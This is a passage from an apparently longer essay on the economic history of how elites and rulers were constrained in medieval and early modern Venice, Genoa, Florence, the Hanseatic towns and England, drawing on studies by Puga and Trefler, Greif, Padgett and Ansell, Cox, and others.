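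The older families fought back, and after four failed motions they won a vote in February 1297 that made it easy for recent members to return and hard for outsiders to enter. A man who had sat in the council during the previous four years needed only 12 votes from a body of forty that the older families controlled. Further laws followed, and by 1323 a man could sit only if his father and grandfather had. Historians call this the *Serrata*, or closure.

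The council more than doubled in size while it was closing, from an average of 415 members to around 950. Puga and Trefler explain this with a model in which the council restricts others only when it could defeat the resulting revolt. Suppose Venice has 100 families: 27 on the council, 43 merchant families who hope to join it, and 30 poor families. Each council family counts double in a fight because the council controls the state's forces. Closing the council would hurt only the 43 merchant families, and the council's strength of 54 is enough to defeat them. Barring outsiders from the best trade would hurt all 73 families outside the council, and they would defeat its 54. But if the council first admits seven of the richest outside families, its 34 families count for 68, enough to defeat the remaining 66.

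The historical sequence was similar. Of the 257 families in the council in 1323, 107 had held no seats in the years just before the closure. After these families joined, the council restricted trade. In the 1320s the state began auctioning the use of its merchant galleys, which carried the most valuable goods, and only nobles could bid. A 1324 law also forbade merchants to ship goods worth more than their assessed wealth.

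To measure the effect, Puga and Trefler examined 381 surviving *colleganza* contracts, in which an investor funded a voyage and a traveling merchant typically kept a quarter of the profit. The colleganza had allowed men with no money of their own to enter long-distance trade. Commoners took part in 51% of these contracts in 1241–1261 and 27% in 1310–1323. From 1324 on, they appear in only one of 34. Different notaries may have had different clients, so the records of a single notary who worked both before and after 1324 are a better guide. Commoners took part in 7 of his 44 contracts before 1324 and 1 of 34 afterward, which shows that the drop was real but that the overall figures probably exaggerate it.

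The nobles then divided among themselves. Fitting out a galley cost so much that families pooled their capital through marriage. Puga and Trefler used records of 6,959 noble marriages between 1400 and 1599 to rank families by how often they married into other well-connected families. The top tenth in the 1400s all came from the quarter of families that had held the most council seats before the closure. None of the families admitted during the closure became important in the marriage network. Between 1495 and 1529, twelve of the best-connected families made half of all investment in the galley trade.

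A narrow group of a checking body's own members can *capture* it, as clearly happened in the Serrata. The doge remained constrained, however, because the families that shut others out still had strong reason to keep him weak.

### The Council of Ten and Marino Falier

Some of those shut out turned to violence. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono and eleven associates forced their way into the council chamber while armed supporters waited in the square outside. Someone had overheard their plans, and the authorities disarmed and executed them that night. In June 1310 two groups of rebels set out for St. Mark's Square, but a defector had betrayed them, and a storm kept them from coordinating their attack. Historians disagree about whether these rebels were mainly opposing the Serrata or pursuing personal and family quarrels.

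A few weeks later, the Council of Ten met for the first time, to hunt down the rebels. It became a permanent security court and formed its own police force in 1319. According to Puga and Trefler, its membership was secret, it was neither appointed by nor accountable to the Great Council, and in the fourteenth century as few as 20 families controlled it. Such a body could have threatened the Republic itself, but in 1355 the threat came from the doge.

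Marino Falier, from the family that had slipped in the council rankings, became doge in 1354. The following spring he joined a conspiracy to kill leading nobles and make himself prince. Some of the conspirators revealed the plot, and the Ten arrested the ringleaders, brought in twenty more nobles to help judge the doge, and had him beheaded on the palace steps. A painted black cloth still fills the space in the hall of the Great Council where his portrait would have hung.

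Falier tried to seize power and was executed for it. It is unclear whether he could have succeeded without the constraints on his office. Other Italian republics did fall to one man or family, as Florence later fell to the Medici, so his ambition was not absurd. But Falier had no army of his own and had to recruit plotters in secret. By then, nearly two centuries of restrictions had left the doge without the means to attempt an open takeover.

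*Self-enforcing Constitutions and Economic Prosperity* (González de Lara, Greif and Jha, 2008) concludes from doges' attempts to become dictators that the people who collect a ruler's taxes, command his ships and carry out his sentences are much better placed than ordinary citizens to resist him, and that every ruler depends on such people. In Venice they came from the great clans. Doges who tried to become dictators usually moved against the clans first, and it was usually the clans that defeated them.

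In Weingast's model, by contrast, the constraint comes from citizens who agree on what counts as a breach. Falier's case supports the clan explanation, since he planned to kill nobles and nobles killed him. The murder of 1172 fits less well, because a crowd killed the doge and the great families then took advantage. After 1355, as González de Lara and her colleagues note, executioners carrying swords walked behind the doge in official processions.

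### Genoa's clans and the hired podestà

Genoa, Venice's main rival at sea, also had great clans, and they were much harder to control. Shortly after 1096 the Genoese formed a commune, a sworn association under elected consuls. Two noble clans, the Maneciano and the Carmadino, had the money and armed men that the commune needed. In *Building a State*, Avner Greif models their relationship as mutual deterrence, in which each clan kept the peace because the other was strong enough to make an attack unprofitable.

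Both clans made money from joint piracy and from trading privileges that foreign rulers granted to Genoa. If one clan conquered the city, it would keep all the income from the privileges, but the joint piracy would end. Suppose the future income from privileges is worth 100, the future income from piracy is worth 20, and the clans share both equally. Peace is then worth 60 to each clan. If one clan has a 60% chance of winning a war that would cost it 5, an attack is worth 0.6 × 100 − 5, or 55, so the clan keeps the peace.

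If the privileges grow to 200, peace is worth 110 to the stronger clan, but an attack is worth 115. Controlling the city has become more valuable, while the balance of arms has stayed the same. To prevent a war, the other clan has to spend more on its defenses, and it may prefer that the city not acquire the extra privileges.

This would explain why Genoa's trade developed slowly before 1154. Pisa, with no more than 60% of Genoa's population, had already gained privileges from Spain to Byzantium. The single clan that dominated Pisa did not have to worry that new wealth would upset a balance at home. Two cities are a small sample, but Genoa's later history also fits the model.

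In 1154 the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa crossed the Alps to restore his control over northern Italy. While he threatened Genoa, each clan had less to gain from seizing the city. The two clans shared the consulate for the first time in 49 years, and Genoa acquired privileges all around the Mediterranean. In 1164 civil war resumed in Germany and the threat receded. Genoa was now much more valuable to control, and the clans went to war that same year. They fought mainly in 1164–1169 and 1189–1194.

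In 1194 another emperor, Henry VI, wanted Genoese ships to help him conquer Sicily. The Carmadino withdrew from the commune and threatened to set up a rival one. The emperor's agent then proposed a solution, which both clans accepted. An outsider called a *podestà* would govern the city, with judicial, administrative and military authority. When the first podestà died during the campaign, the Genoese appointed the next one without consulting the emperor. After that they hired their own, usually for a year at a time.

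Greif argues that the podestà kept the peace because he was fairly weak. Suppose each clan has a strength of 10 and the podestà has 3, which is too little to rule the city. If clan A attacks clan B, he and B together have 13 against A's 10, so A is better off not attacking. B has to fight too, because the podestà will not defend a clan that does not defend itself.

Clan A could try to bribe the podestà to help it defeat clan B. But after they had won, A would have a strength of 10 against his 3 and could refuse to pay. The podestà knows this, so he prefers his generous salary, which he can expect to receive only if no clan has taken over by the end of his term. A stronger podestà could force A to pay, so he would be more tempted to accept the bribe.

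The Genoese also had to prevent the podestà from forming friendships and family ties that might have made such a promise believable. A council with members from each district selected him under the outgoing podestà's supervision. He and his close relatives could not marry, buy property, do business or socialize in Genoa. Each clan dominated a part of the city, so he moved from quarter to quarter until the Genoese built him a residence. When his term ended, he had to stay for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct and fined him for any breaches. He and his soldiers then had to leave and could not return for several years.

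The arrangement worked very well for several generations. Long-distance trade grew by at least 6% a year between 1191 and 1214, about twice the earlier rate, and by 1314 it was more than 46 times its level in 1160. But the podestà could keep the peace only while the clans were about equally strong. If clan A's strength grows from 10 to 14, clan B and the podestà can no longer match it with their combined strength of 13.

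The podestà had no reason to stop the clans from preparing for war, and he didn't try. They fortified their houses, recruited followers and taught their sons to take revenge. Families merged into larger groups called *alberghi*. Trade also enriched families outside the old clans, and they formed their own armed factions. From 1311 the Genoese tried stronger rulers, including the king of Germany. The podestà system broke down for good in 1339, and the city had 39 revolts and civil wars over the next 200 years.

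In Greif's account, Genoa became stable only when Andrea Doria set up a republic of nobles on the Venetian model in 1528. Its constitution sorted the nobles into 28 groups called alberghi and gave each equal representation through another elaborate mixture of votes and lots. But in *Much ado about nothing*, Molinari simulates the procedure with data on the actual nobility and concludes that it was too biased to bring harmony.

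### Were the Venetian rules self-enforcing?

Venice weakened its clans, while Genoa's podestà only balanced that city's clans against each other. González de Lara and her colleagues attribute Venice's success to how it distributed offices. Members of the Great Council served short terms on many overlapping boards and could not serve two terms in a row. Committees drawn by lot nominated the important officials, and state attorneys examined every official when his term ended. A large armed following did not help a man much in this system, so the clans gradually declined.

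Venice may also have had an easier start. The lagoon had no powerful feudal lords in the ninth century, while Genoa's two clans descended from a feudal viscount and already had military resources when the commune began. Distributing offices by lot might not have disarmed the clans.

*Constraining Elites* (Smith and Al-Bawwab, 2016) argues that the Venetian constitution was self-enforcing because it gave the nobles incentives to monitor and constrain one another. *The Administrative Foundations of Constitutionalism* (González de Lara, 2013) argues that Venetian courts and regulators spread the profits of trade widely, which gave many people something to lose if anyone took over the city and left few with a reason to try.

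Puga and Trefler see the same institutions, from 1297 on, as the instruments of an oligarchy. Both sides can largely be right, because the nobles could maintain rules that bound the doge and each other but did not protect anyone outside their ranks. The two sides disagree about when a small group took control. Smith and Al-Bawwab say that no dominant coalition emerged until the late Renaissance, but Puga and Trefler describe one tightening its hold from 1297. The contracts and marriage records support the earlier date for control of wealth. The evidence on political control is more mixed, since hundreds of nobles still sat in the Great Council and could enter the draw for the committees that chose the doge.

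González de Lara's explanation works best for the period before the trade restrictions of the 1320s. It can't fully explain why doges remained constrained for more than 450 years afterward, when a few families took most of the profits from the galleys. Many nobles had become poor by the late 1300s, and they might have made useful allies for an ambitious doge. But the richer nobles reshaped the patronage system to give poorer ones paid government posts, which the historian Donald Queller called "welfare jobs for poor nobles." A noble who lived on such a post had good reason to defend the council that provided it.

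## Guilds: boycotts of rulers and the Medici takeover of Florence

A guild was an association of people in the same occupation, usually with a legal right to keep others out of it. By the thirteenth century, merchants and craftsmen across much of Europe belonged to guilds, and in most towns a man needed a guild's license to work in its trade. Merchants used guilds to protect themselves against foreign rulers who might rob them. Craftsmen used them to limit how large any one master's business could grow. In Florence, guild members also ran the government, where they had to contain one very rich family, the Medici. Guilds were much better at restraining foreign rulers than at restraining their own richest members or the Medici.

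### Why one merchant's threat was not enough

A medieval ruler who wanted trade had to convince foreign merchants that he would not take their goods once they arrived. Their home cities could rarely threaten him with force, because attacking a distant port was expensive and risky, but the merchants could stay away. Edward I of England admitted in 1283 that poor protection was discouraging many merchants from coming to his kingdom.

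Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast published a model of this problem in 1994, which Greif later reworked as the chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*. If a robbed merchant's only response is never to return, the ruler loses the taxes that merchant would have paid, which is enough to protect merchants while trade is small. But each additional merchant adds less to the ruler's income than the one before. At the efficient volume of trade, where the total gains are largest, the last merchant adds almost nothing, so the ruler loses almost nothing by robbing him.

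Suppose that when *n* merchants visit a port, losing one costs the ruler 10 − *n*/10 in taxes every year. Each merchant carries goods worth 20, and the ruler values a steady income at ten times its yearly amount. With 50 merchants, losing one costs him 5 a year, or 50 in all, which is more than the 20 he would gain by robbing him. With 90 merchants, losing one costs only 10 in all, so robbery pays. Merchants can foresee this, so trade stops growing at 80 merchants, although it would be most valuable at 100.

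If all 100 would leave together, the ruler would lose 495 a year, or 4,950 in all, while robbing them all would bring him only 2,000. But this deters him only if the boycott holds. Once the port is empty, the first merchant to return is worth nearly 10 a year to the ruler, so the ruler has good reason to treat him well. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the next 79. A ruler who expects 80 merchants to return can gain 400 by robbing the other 20 and lose taxes worth only 190.

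In Weingast's game with two groups of citizens, the ruler has to bribe one group to abandon the other. A ruler facing a merchant boycott barely needs a bribe, because the boycott itself makes his promises to boycott-breakers believable. Greif and his co-authors conclude that merchants needed an organization that could both call a boycott and punish members who broke it. A guild with a monopoly at home could punish a disobedient member by denying him his share of the profits. Under Flemish rules of 1240, a merchant who defied a ban could no longer sell, lodge, eat or ship his cloth with the others.

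### The German boycotts of Bruges

Bruges, the great market of Flanders, granted German merchants extensive privileges in 1252 and then repeatedly violated them. The Germans had an office there, the *Kontor*, run by six elected aldermen. In 1280 they and most of the other foreign merchants moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg. After two years of negotiation, Bruges signed a new agreement and the merchants came back. The city then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards but ignored its agreement with the Germans.

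This is unusually good evidence, because the same city treated two groups of merchants differently at the same time. Greif's explanation is that the Italians and Spaniards were well organized, while the Kontor had authority only over Germans in Bruges, so it could not punish a merchant back in Germany who broke a boycott.

The German towns developed that power in a dispute with Norway. After Norwegians plundered a German ship in 1284, the towns stopped exporting grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. A chronicler reports a famine so severe that the Norwegians had to make amends. Bremen refused to join the embargo, and the other towns shut its merchants out of every Kontor. The embargoing towns formed the core of the Hanse, a league that by about 1300 included merchant guilds from some 70 cities.

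From 1307 to 1309 the Germans boycotted Bruges again, this time without the other foreigners. Bruges gave way and kept to the new charters for decades. Relations worsened around 1350, mainly because Bruges would not compensate the Germans for their losses in the war between England and France. In 1356 the first general assembly of the Hanse took control of the Kontor, and two years later the Hanse declared another boycott, with permanent expulsion for any town or merchant that broke it. Bruges offered privileges to Kampen and Cologne. Kampen, which was outside the Hanse, accepted, but Cologne, a member, refused. In 1360 Bruges settled, and the parties wrote out the merchants' privileges in great detail to prevent one-sided interpretations.

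Bruges had shown that it was willing and able to mistreat the German merchants, and it stopped once their guild could coerce its own members. The guild therefore did constrain a stronger party, but only after gaining this power over its members.

Harbord and von der Fehr (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, dispute this last point. In their version of the model, a guild must be able to restrict its membership but need not punish members who break boycotts. The expulsion of Bremen fits both accounts, since it punished a member and restricted membership. The ships in the Danish straits are harder to explain unless the towns expected some of their own merchants to cheat.

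Guilds had much less power over their own rulers. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie 2014) describes guilds and rulers as partners. The ruler granted and enforced a monopoly, and the guild gave him part of the profits. Greif had asked why powerful rulers would help foreign merchants set up guilds if guilds were merely cartels, and he took the rulers' help as a sign that guilds made trade safer. Ogilvie's account suggests instead that rulers helped because guilds paid them.

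Her explanation works better for guilds at home than for the Germans in Bruges, who had to leave the city to get what it had already promised them. When home governments turned against guilds, the guilds usually could not stop them. The English crown confiscated the guilds' religious property in the 1530s and 1540s, Leiden abolished its craft guilds, and France abolished all its guilds in 1791.

### Did guilds restrain their richest masters?

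Many craft guilds limited how much business one master could do by allowing him only one workshop, a fixed number of apprentices and journeymen (trained workers who were not yet masters), and a set quota of goods to make or sell. A weaver who could afford twelve looms could run only three if the guild let him employ only enough people for three. Some guilds also forbade him to subcontract to poorer masters, which would have been an easy way around the limit.

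These rules limited masters' strength rather than their abuse of it, and authorities outside the guild enforced them. Ogilvie finds many cases in which public authorities punished masters for exceeding their quotas, employing women or using banned techniques. In 1669 a town court fined the weaver Hannss Schrotter a maidservant's average annual wage for having a female servant weave.

It is less clear how often the limits held back the richest. Ogilvie has published two databases on European guilds, with 12,051 descriptions of what they did and 5,333 measurements, drawn from more than a thousand sources. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*, which summarizes the results, she judges that the limits probably reduced inequality among masters, but that rich oligarchies still dominated many guilds. She does not quantify either tendency. A fine for exceeding a quota shows that a guild sometimes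 enforced its rule, but not that it would have fined one of its own leaders.

The evidence that guilds kept poorer people out is much stronger. Entry fees averaged more than a year's income. Over 99% of guilds admitted no women except masters' widows, and widows headed 18% of town households but only 8% of guild workshops. Guild masters made up 12–13% of the inhabitants of sixteenth-century London and Augsburg, but at most 5% in Paris, Florence and Turin. Some guilds capped the number of masters. The clockmakers' guild in seventeenth-century Paris, a city of half a million people, allowed only 72 masters.

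Other historians rate guilds more highly. According to a review of Ogilvie's book *The European Guilds*, scholars around 2000 began to see apparently selfish guild rules as clever solutions to market failures, especially in training and innovation. Some also doubt that guilds could enforce their restrictions. The historian S. R. Epstein argued that one group of German worsted weavers did not ration entry, because masters could take any number of apprentices. But according to *The trouble with guilds*, those weavers had set quotas in 1611.

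The best evidence on this side comes from *Access to the trade*, a study of masters and apprentices in a large sample of European towns between 1600 and 1800. Most of them were immigrants or locals unrelated to a master, especially in larger towns, so guilds were not generally closed to people outside masters' families. But the study counts only people who got in, so it can't show how many never applied because they could not pay, or whether the newcomers could restrain the rich masters.

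### How guild members governed Florence

In Florence, guild members tried to constrain the powerful through the city's government. Nobles held most of the high offices until 1282, when the guilds began to supply the city's chief magistrates, the *priors*. The Ordinances of Justice of 1293 barred the *magnates*, powerful noble families with a record of violence, from the highest offices. They also created a Standard-bearer of Justice, who led the guild militia and carried out the sentences of the *podestà*, a hired foreign judge like those in Genoa.

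The militia could not always protect this arrangement. In 1301 the faction leader Corso Donati entered the city backed by French troops, attacked the palace of the priors and forced the election of a government of his allies. Magnate families also kept their money and connections, so they still had some influence despite the ban on holding office.

From 1328 the Florentines filled their highest offices by lot. Every few years a commission held a *scrutiny*, in which it voted on who was fit to serve. Officials put the approved names into leather bags, kept the bags locked in the church of Santa Croce, and drew a name whenever a place became vacant. A reform in 1343 settled most of the details.

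| Office | Members | Term | Places each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signoria: the Standard-bearer of Justice and eight priors | 9 | 2 months | 54 |
| The Good Men, an advisory council | 12 | 3 months | 48 |
| Standard-bearers of the Companies, an advisory council | 16 | 4 months | 48 |

After his term, a man could not return to the same office for a year, and his relatives had to wait eight months. *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (Belloc, Drago et al., 2022) finds that this system spread power widely. Between 1393 and 1426, members of 387 families held office, and the Ridolfi, who served most often, held only 56 of the 3,574 terms. Men who served more often were slightly richer in 1427, but not if they had served more often only because they were lucky in the draw, so holding office did not in itself make men rich.

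But the lottery was only as fair as the list of names, and the men in power were already interfering with the list in the 1340s, when they sometimes had officials called *accoppiatori* preselect candidates. Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview* dates another device, a special small bag for the names of men whom the regime trusted, to about 1387. The Medici later made much greater use of both.

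### The Medici network

Giovanni de' Medici founded the family bank in 1397, and his son Cosimo expanded it. In the 1420s Florence went to war with Milan. Its usual taxes and forced loans could not cover the cost, so the city turned to voluntary loans at high interest. Belloc and colleagues calculate that Cosimo and his brother Lorenzo provided 28% of this money between 1427 and 1434. The city's limits on holding office did not restrict how much a man could lend, and Florence came to depend on a private citizen for its defense.

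Cosimo also had an unusual set of followers. Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, examined 215 politically active families and found that the Medici's supporters were about as rich as their opponents, the "oligarchs" grouped around the Albizzi family. Median family wealth was 20,874 florins for the Medici side and 21,053 for the oligarchs. Padgett and Ansell could also map marriages, business partnerships, loans and friendships for 92 of the families. Of the families connected to the rest of the elite only through the Medici, 93% joined the Medici party.

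The oligarchs had married one another so often that many families had a reasonable claim to lead. The Medici's supporters were connected mainly through the Medici and had few ties to one another. Padgett and Ansell measured how centralized each party was with a score that is 0 when every family is equally central and 1 when all connections run through one family. The Medici party scored 0.362 for marriages and 0.429 for business ties and loans, while the oligarchs scored 0.184 and 0.198.

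The Medici mostly married into old families from other parts of the city and did business with newer families in their own quarter. Only 14% of their marriages were within the quarter, compared with 59% of their economic ties. The old families looked down on the new ones and rarely met them, so the two groups were unlikely to combine against the Medici.

The 93% may be somewhat inflated. The list of Medici supporters comes mainly from letters to and from the Medici, so a family in close contact with them was more likely to appear on it. The gap between the two parties' scores is harder to attribute to this bias, and it fits what happened in 1434.

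Padgett and Ansell do not think Cosimo planned any of this. In 1378 wool workers and artisans had briefly taken over the government, and some old families, including the Medici, had cooperated with them. When the oligarchs regained power in 1382, they refused to marry into these families, so the Medici had to marry elsewhere, often into other outcast families with few connections. The oligarchs meant the boycott to keep such families weak, but it left many of them dependent on the Medici.

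### The showdown and the bags

In September 1433 a Signoria that included friends of the Albizzi arrested Cosimo and banished him. The banishment constrained him for a year, but his followers stayed in Florence, and he could still send them secret instructions from Venice. The Signoria drawn for September 1434 included friends of his.

Late that month Rinaldo degli Albizzi told his supporters to bring armed men to a square to seize the government palace. Only some came, and they looked around, talked with one another and began to drift away. Rinaldo called for more men, with little effect. The Medici's supporters went straight to the palace to defend the priors, even though Cosimo was still in Venice. The oligarchs faced a coordination problem, while the Medici's followers could take their lead from one family.

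The Signoria then called an assembly of citizens, which set up a special commission. The commission recalled Cosimo and exiled Rinaldo. A new scrutiny followed, and officials filled new bags.

Cosimo kept the lottery and never took a permanent office, serving only three two-month terms as Standard-bearer of Justice. The Medici had the accoppiatori control which names went into the bags. If 40% of the names belong to friends of the family, a fair draw of eight priors produces a friendly majority about 17% of the time. If the accoppiatori raise the share to 80%, the chance rises to about 94%, but the draw itself is still fair, so someone watching only the draw would not detect the manipulation.

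In the recorded draws before 1427, only three families with a known allegiance came up significantly more often than chance would suggest, one that supported the Medici and two that opposed them. Between 1427 and 1456, every such family supported the Medici. Belloc and colleagues also find that power did not become more concentrated overall. Some 145 families that had held no office between 1393 and 1426 received about a fifth of the places over the next thirty years. They were richer on average than the families already in office, and they had been paying heavy taxes without a share in government.

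Even a place in the bags was valuable. *Florentine Renaissance Resources* (Herlihy, Litchfield and colleagues, 2000) describes a surviving slip from 1431 with the name of Zanobi Strozzi, who at 19 was too young to serve. Under the Medici, officials added many more such names to show which young men could expect a political future. This let the family reward people without giving them any power.

Office also became profitable. Each additional term between 1427 and 1456 was associated with a rise of 2.85 percentiles in a man's position in the 1457 wealth distribution, and each term between 1457 and 1479 with a rise of 4.54 percentiles by 1480. These figures do not prove that office caused the gains, because the Medici were now choosing who served. But Florence also began paying the family's supporters higher interest on loans to the city than it paid other lenders. Belloc, Drago and Galbiati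 (2024), in *The Medici's quiet coup*, conclude that office had changed from a civic duty into a way to get rich.

The old families of Venice had passed laws to close the Great Council, whereas the Medici changed almost none of Florence's formal rules, so their opponents had no obvious breach to rally against. The republic's formal institutions may still have slightly limited how the Medici governed, though they did not stop them from governing. Belloc and colleagues suggest that Cosimo kept sharing out offices because he would have lost support and tax revenue under a narrower regime.

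The family's hold on the city depended on its bank, which declined after Cosimo died in 1464. In 1478 conspirators led by the Pazzi family killed Cosimo's grandson Giuliano in the cathedral, but his brother Lorenzo escaped. Two years later a new Council of Seventy took over some of the Signoria's powers. The Florentines expelled the Medici only in November 1494, when a French army had invaded Italy and the bank was failing. They then replaced the bags with a Great Council of more than 3,000 members, which lasted until the Medici returned in 1512.

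## England: from Magna Carta to the settlement of 1689

The Medici took over Florence without clearly breaking its rules, whereas the English barons of 1215 wrote down what their king could not do and specified who would punish him if he did it. Their arrangement lasted about twelve weeks. Parliament did not have penalties it could use against a king without starting a war until after 1688.

### The twenty-five barons of 1215

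Between 1202 and 1204 King John lost Normandy and most of his family's other lands in France, and he taxed his subjects heavily to win them back. His allies lost the decisive battle at Bouvines in July 1214, and many of his barons rebelled. When London joined them the following May, he had to negotiate. In June, at Runnymede on the Thames, he agreed to the peace treaty later called Magna Carta.

Most of Magna Carta's sixty or so clauses limited what the king could do to his subjects and their property. Clause 61, the security clause, set out what would happen if he broke the others. In the Magna Carta Project's translation, the barons choose twenty-five of their number, and four of these take any complaint to the king. If he does not put the matter right within forty days, the four refer it to all twenty-five, who decide by majority. The twenty-five and "the commune of the whole land" may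 then seize his castles, lands and possessions until he makes amends. They may not harm him, his queen or his children, and afterward they must obey him as before.

The clause also dealt with the coordination problem. Anyone in the kingdom could swear to obey the twenty-five against King John, who promised to order the reluctant to swear too. John also promised never to ask anyone to release him from the charter.

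The drafting was careful, but the only penalty was to seize castles held by the king's soldiers, which meant civil war. There was also no neutral judge, so John would have had to accept the rulings of men who gained by ruling against him. In Magna Carta 800th's *The 25 Barons of Magna Carta*, the historian Nigel Saul describes the twenty-five as mostly hard-line opponents of John whose main duties as enforcers were military. John had taken land from several of them, and according to the Magna Carta Project's commentary, they probably helped decide which lands he had to give back.

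The peace soon collapsed. According to Vincent's *Magna Carta*, the barons refused to surrender London, and John refused to dismiss his foreign sheriffs and constables. Each side kept what it would need if the other attacked, much as Caesar and Pompey did in 50 BC. John could also appeal to an outside authority, the pope, whom he had accepted as his overlord in 1213. The pope annulled the charter in August 1215. War resumed in September, and the barons invited Louis, the French king's son, to lead them. They did not try to persuade Louis to adopt the charter. Vincent thinks French kings found it as repugnant as John did.

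John died in October 1216. The ministers of his nine-year-old son, Henry III, reissued the charter within weeks to win support, but left out the security clause and the clauses on consent to taxation. In 1225 Henry reissued it again in return for a tax. Later kings faced no standing committee authorized to attack them, but they still needed money, and Parliament developed partly from the assemblies they called to ask for it.

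### How the Stuart kings evaded Parliament

By the seventeenth century English kings needed Parliament's consent for new taxes, but the Stuarts, who came to the throne in 1603, kept finding ways to raise money without it. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) gives many examples. James I sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number. He then sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. In 1617 he borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year. He paid that year's interest but refused to repay the loan, and the lenders were not repaid until 1628. Judges who ruled against the Crown could lose their posts, as Chief Justice Coke did.

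These quarrels contributed to a civil war, and in 1649 Parliament's side beheaded Charles I. The monarchy returned in 1660, and in 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt. The Crown also began replacing the charters of towns that elected members of Parliament, to keep out the Whigs, who had tried to bar Charles's Catholic brother James from the throne. In the mid-1680s the towns with new charters elected 104 members, and only one was a Whig.

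This closely resembles Weingast's model, in which a ruler takes from one group while the other stands aside. The Tories, the party friendlier to the Crown, benefited from the Whigs' exclusion. But after James II became king, he turned on the Tories as well, which gave both parties a reason to resist him. In 1688 leading men from both parties invited his nephew and son-in-law, the Dutch leader William of Orange, to intervene. William landed with an army, many of James's officers deserted, and James fled to France. Parliament offered the crown to William and his wife Mary, James's daughter. The English had coordinated against their king, but they also had help from foreign troops.

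### What Parliament controlled after 1688

A king could escape Parliament's control by crushing it with troops, finding money elsewhere or filling it with his own supporters. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, points out that a king needed only one of these methods to work, so Parliament had to block all three. In Cox's account, the laws and practices of 1689–1706 were the first to do so.

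The Bill of Rights of 1689 limited the king's strength, not only his abuse of it, by banning a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. A king who planned to use force would therefore have to break the law early, while his opponents still had time to organize.

**Taxes.** Parliament had granted James II most of his revenue for life. It granted William the customs duties for two terms of six months, then for one, four and five years. Cox estimates how much of each king's income Parliament could threaten to cut off, giving less weight to money it could stop only years later. William's income was about £2.9 million a year, of which about £0.7 million was permanent. Parliament could end the other £2.2 million within a year. At a discount rate of 10%, that threat was worth £2 million (2.2/1.1), or 69% of his income, compared with 7% for James.

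Parliament could safely grant the king more money because it now had to trust him only for short periods. It also specified more closely how he could spend the money and audited the accounts more often. Tax receipts had averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685. They had more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700.

A king who could borrow without Parliament's approval could spend first and then make Parliament choose between raising taxes and leaving his lenders unpaid. William kept this power until 1693, when he badly needed money for a war with France and one of his customs grants was about to expire. He then accepted that new long-term debt required Parliament's approval. In 1694, lenders to the government founded the Bank of England, which could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent.

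Parliament's role in short-term borrowing had grown even earlier. It authorized loans worth about 5% of royal income a year under Charles II and James II, and about 75% in William's first years. The war does not fully explain the increase, since the figure was still 46% in 1699–1700, when England was at peace.

**Ministers.** Parliament could not easily use its control of money during a war, because an unpaid army might lose. Deposing the king was even riskier. Parliament gradually found a less risky penalty, which historians call ministerial responsibility. The king had to act on the advice of his ministers, who answered for that advice and could no longer excuse themselves by saying they had followed his orders. If Parliament objected to a minister, it could withhold money until the king dismissed him. A king would rarely risk his revenue to save one minister, so Parliament seldom had to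 carry out the threat.

Like the doges of Venice, English kings depended on other people to carry out their orders, and those people now had reason to fear Parliament. As early as 1681, the poet John Dryden wrote that a king who must always act on advice "can neither do wrong nor right, nor indeed anything."

Cox (2011), in *War, Moral Hazard, and Ministerial Responsibility*, considers ministerial responsibility the central part of the settlement. In this view, the kings' broken promises to lenders were only a symptom of moral hazard, the temptation to take risks when other people bear the consequences. The remedy was to make royal advisers answer for the results of royal policy. For example, according to *Sovereign credibility and public revenue*, no one ever challenged the king's legal right to borrow. But he could not use it without ministers whom Parliament could remove.

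The Bill of Rights does not mention ministerial responsibility, which took years to develop. Cox, unlike most historians, includes it in the settlement. The other powers would probably not have worked well without it, because Parliament would have had only drastic penalties to choose from.

### Was William constrained?

North and Weingast give two reasons why the settlement was self-enforcing. First, Parliament had dethroned two kings in forty years, so a third had to take the threat of removal seriously, and the Declaration of Rights set out what would provoke it. Second, Parliament agreed to fund the government properly, which gave the king less reason to break the settlement.

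Cox doubts that the threat of removal did much, because it was too dangerous to use over misspent money. Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, add that the threat was hardly new. James II knew what had happened to his father, Charles I, and it didn't stop him. This is a strong objection to the idea that kings learned a lesson from 1688. The threat may still have discouraged a king from answering a refused tax with force. But Parliament had been able to threaten rebellion for decades. Like the twenty-five barons, it had lacked a smaller penalty.

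Pincus and Robinson also argue that the settlement contained few new rules. A fourteenth-century statute had already called for a parliament every year, Parliament had abolished the king's special courts in 1641, and Charles II had accepted a commission to audit his accounts in 1667. The Declaration of Rights said only that parliaments should meet frequently. Yet from 1689 Parliament met every year, and its sessions lasted almost twice as long as before. Cox replies that one rule in the Bill of Rights was new, a ban on collecting a tax "for longer time" than Parliament had granted it.

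Even so, earlier kings had evaded most of the rules that William kept, so the wording of those rules can't be the main reason he kept them. Pincus and Robinson explain the change by party politics. William didn't want to be a weak king, but above all he wanted to fight Louis XIV of France, and only the Whigs would pay for the kind of war he had in mind. The cost of war weakened the king in England because Parliament controlled the money. It can't explain the change by itself, since Louis fought the same wars without giving up much authority at home.

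If William gave up powers to get his war, his concessions look partly like a trade. He wanted the customs revenue for life and did not get it, but he got the war, which he wanted most. The years after the peace of 1697 are a better test of whether Parliament could constrain him, because he got nothing in return for giving way. William wanted to keep a large army in case the war resumed. Parliament cut his forces in England to 7,000 men and made him send his Dutch guards home in 1699, although he personally asked the House of Commons to let them stay. He was an experienced commander with loyal troops, and he thought about abdicating, but he obeyed.

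### What the lenders thought

North and Weingast's best-known evidence comes from the market for government debt. If lenders believed the new arrangements bound the Crown, they should have been willing to lend it more at lower interest rates.

| Year | Government spending (£ million) | Government debt (£ million) | Interest on new long-term loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.0 | None made; short-term loans cost 6–30% |
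| 1695 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 8% and 14% (in 1694) |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 | 6.3% |
| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 | 5% (in 1721) |
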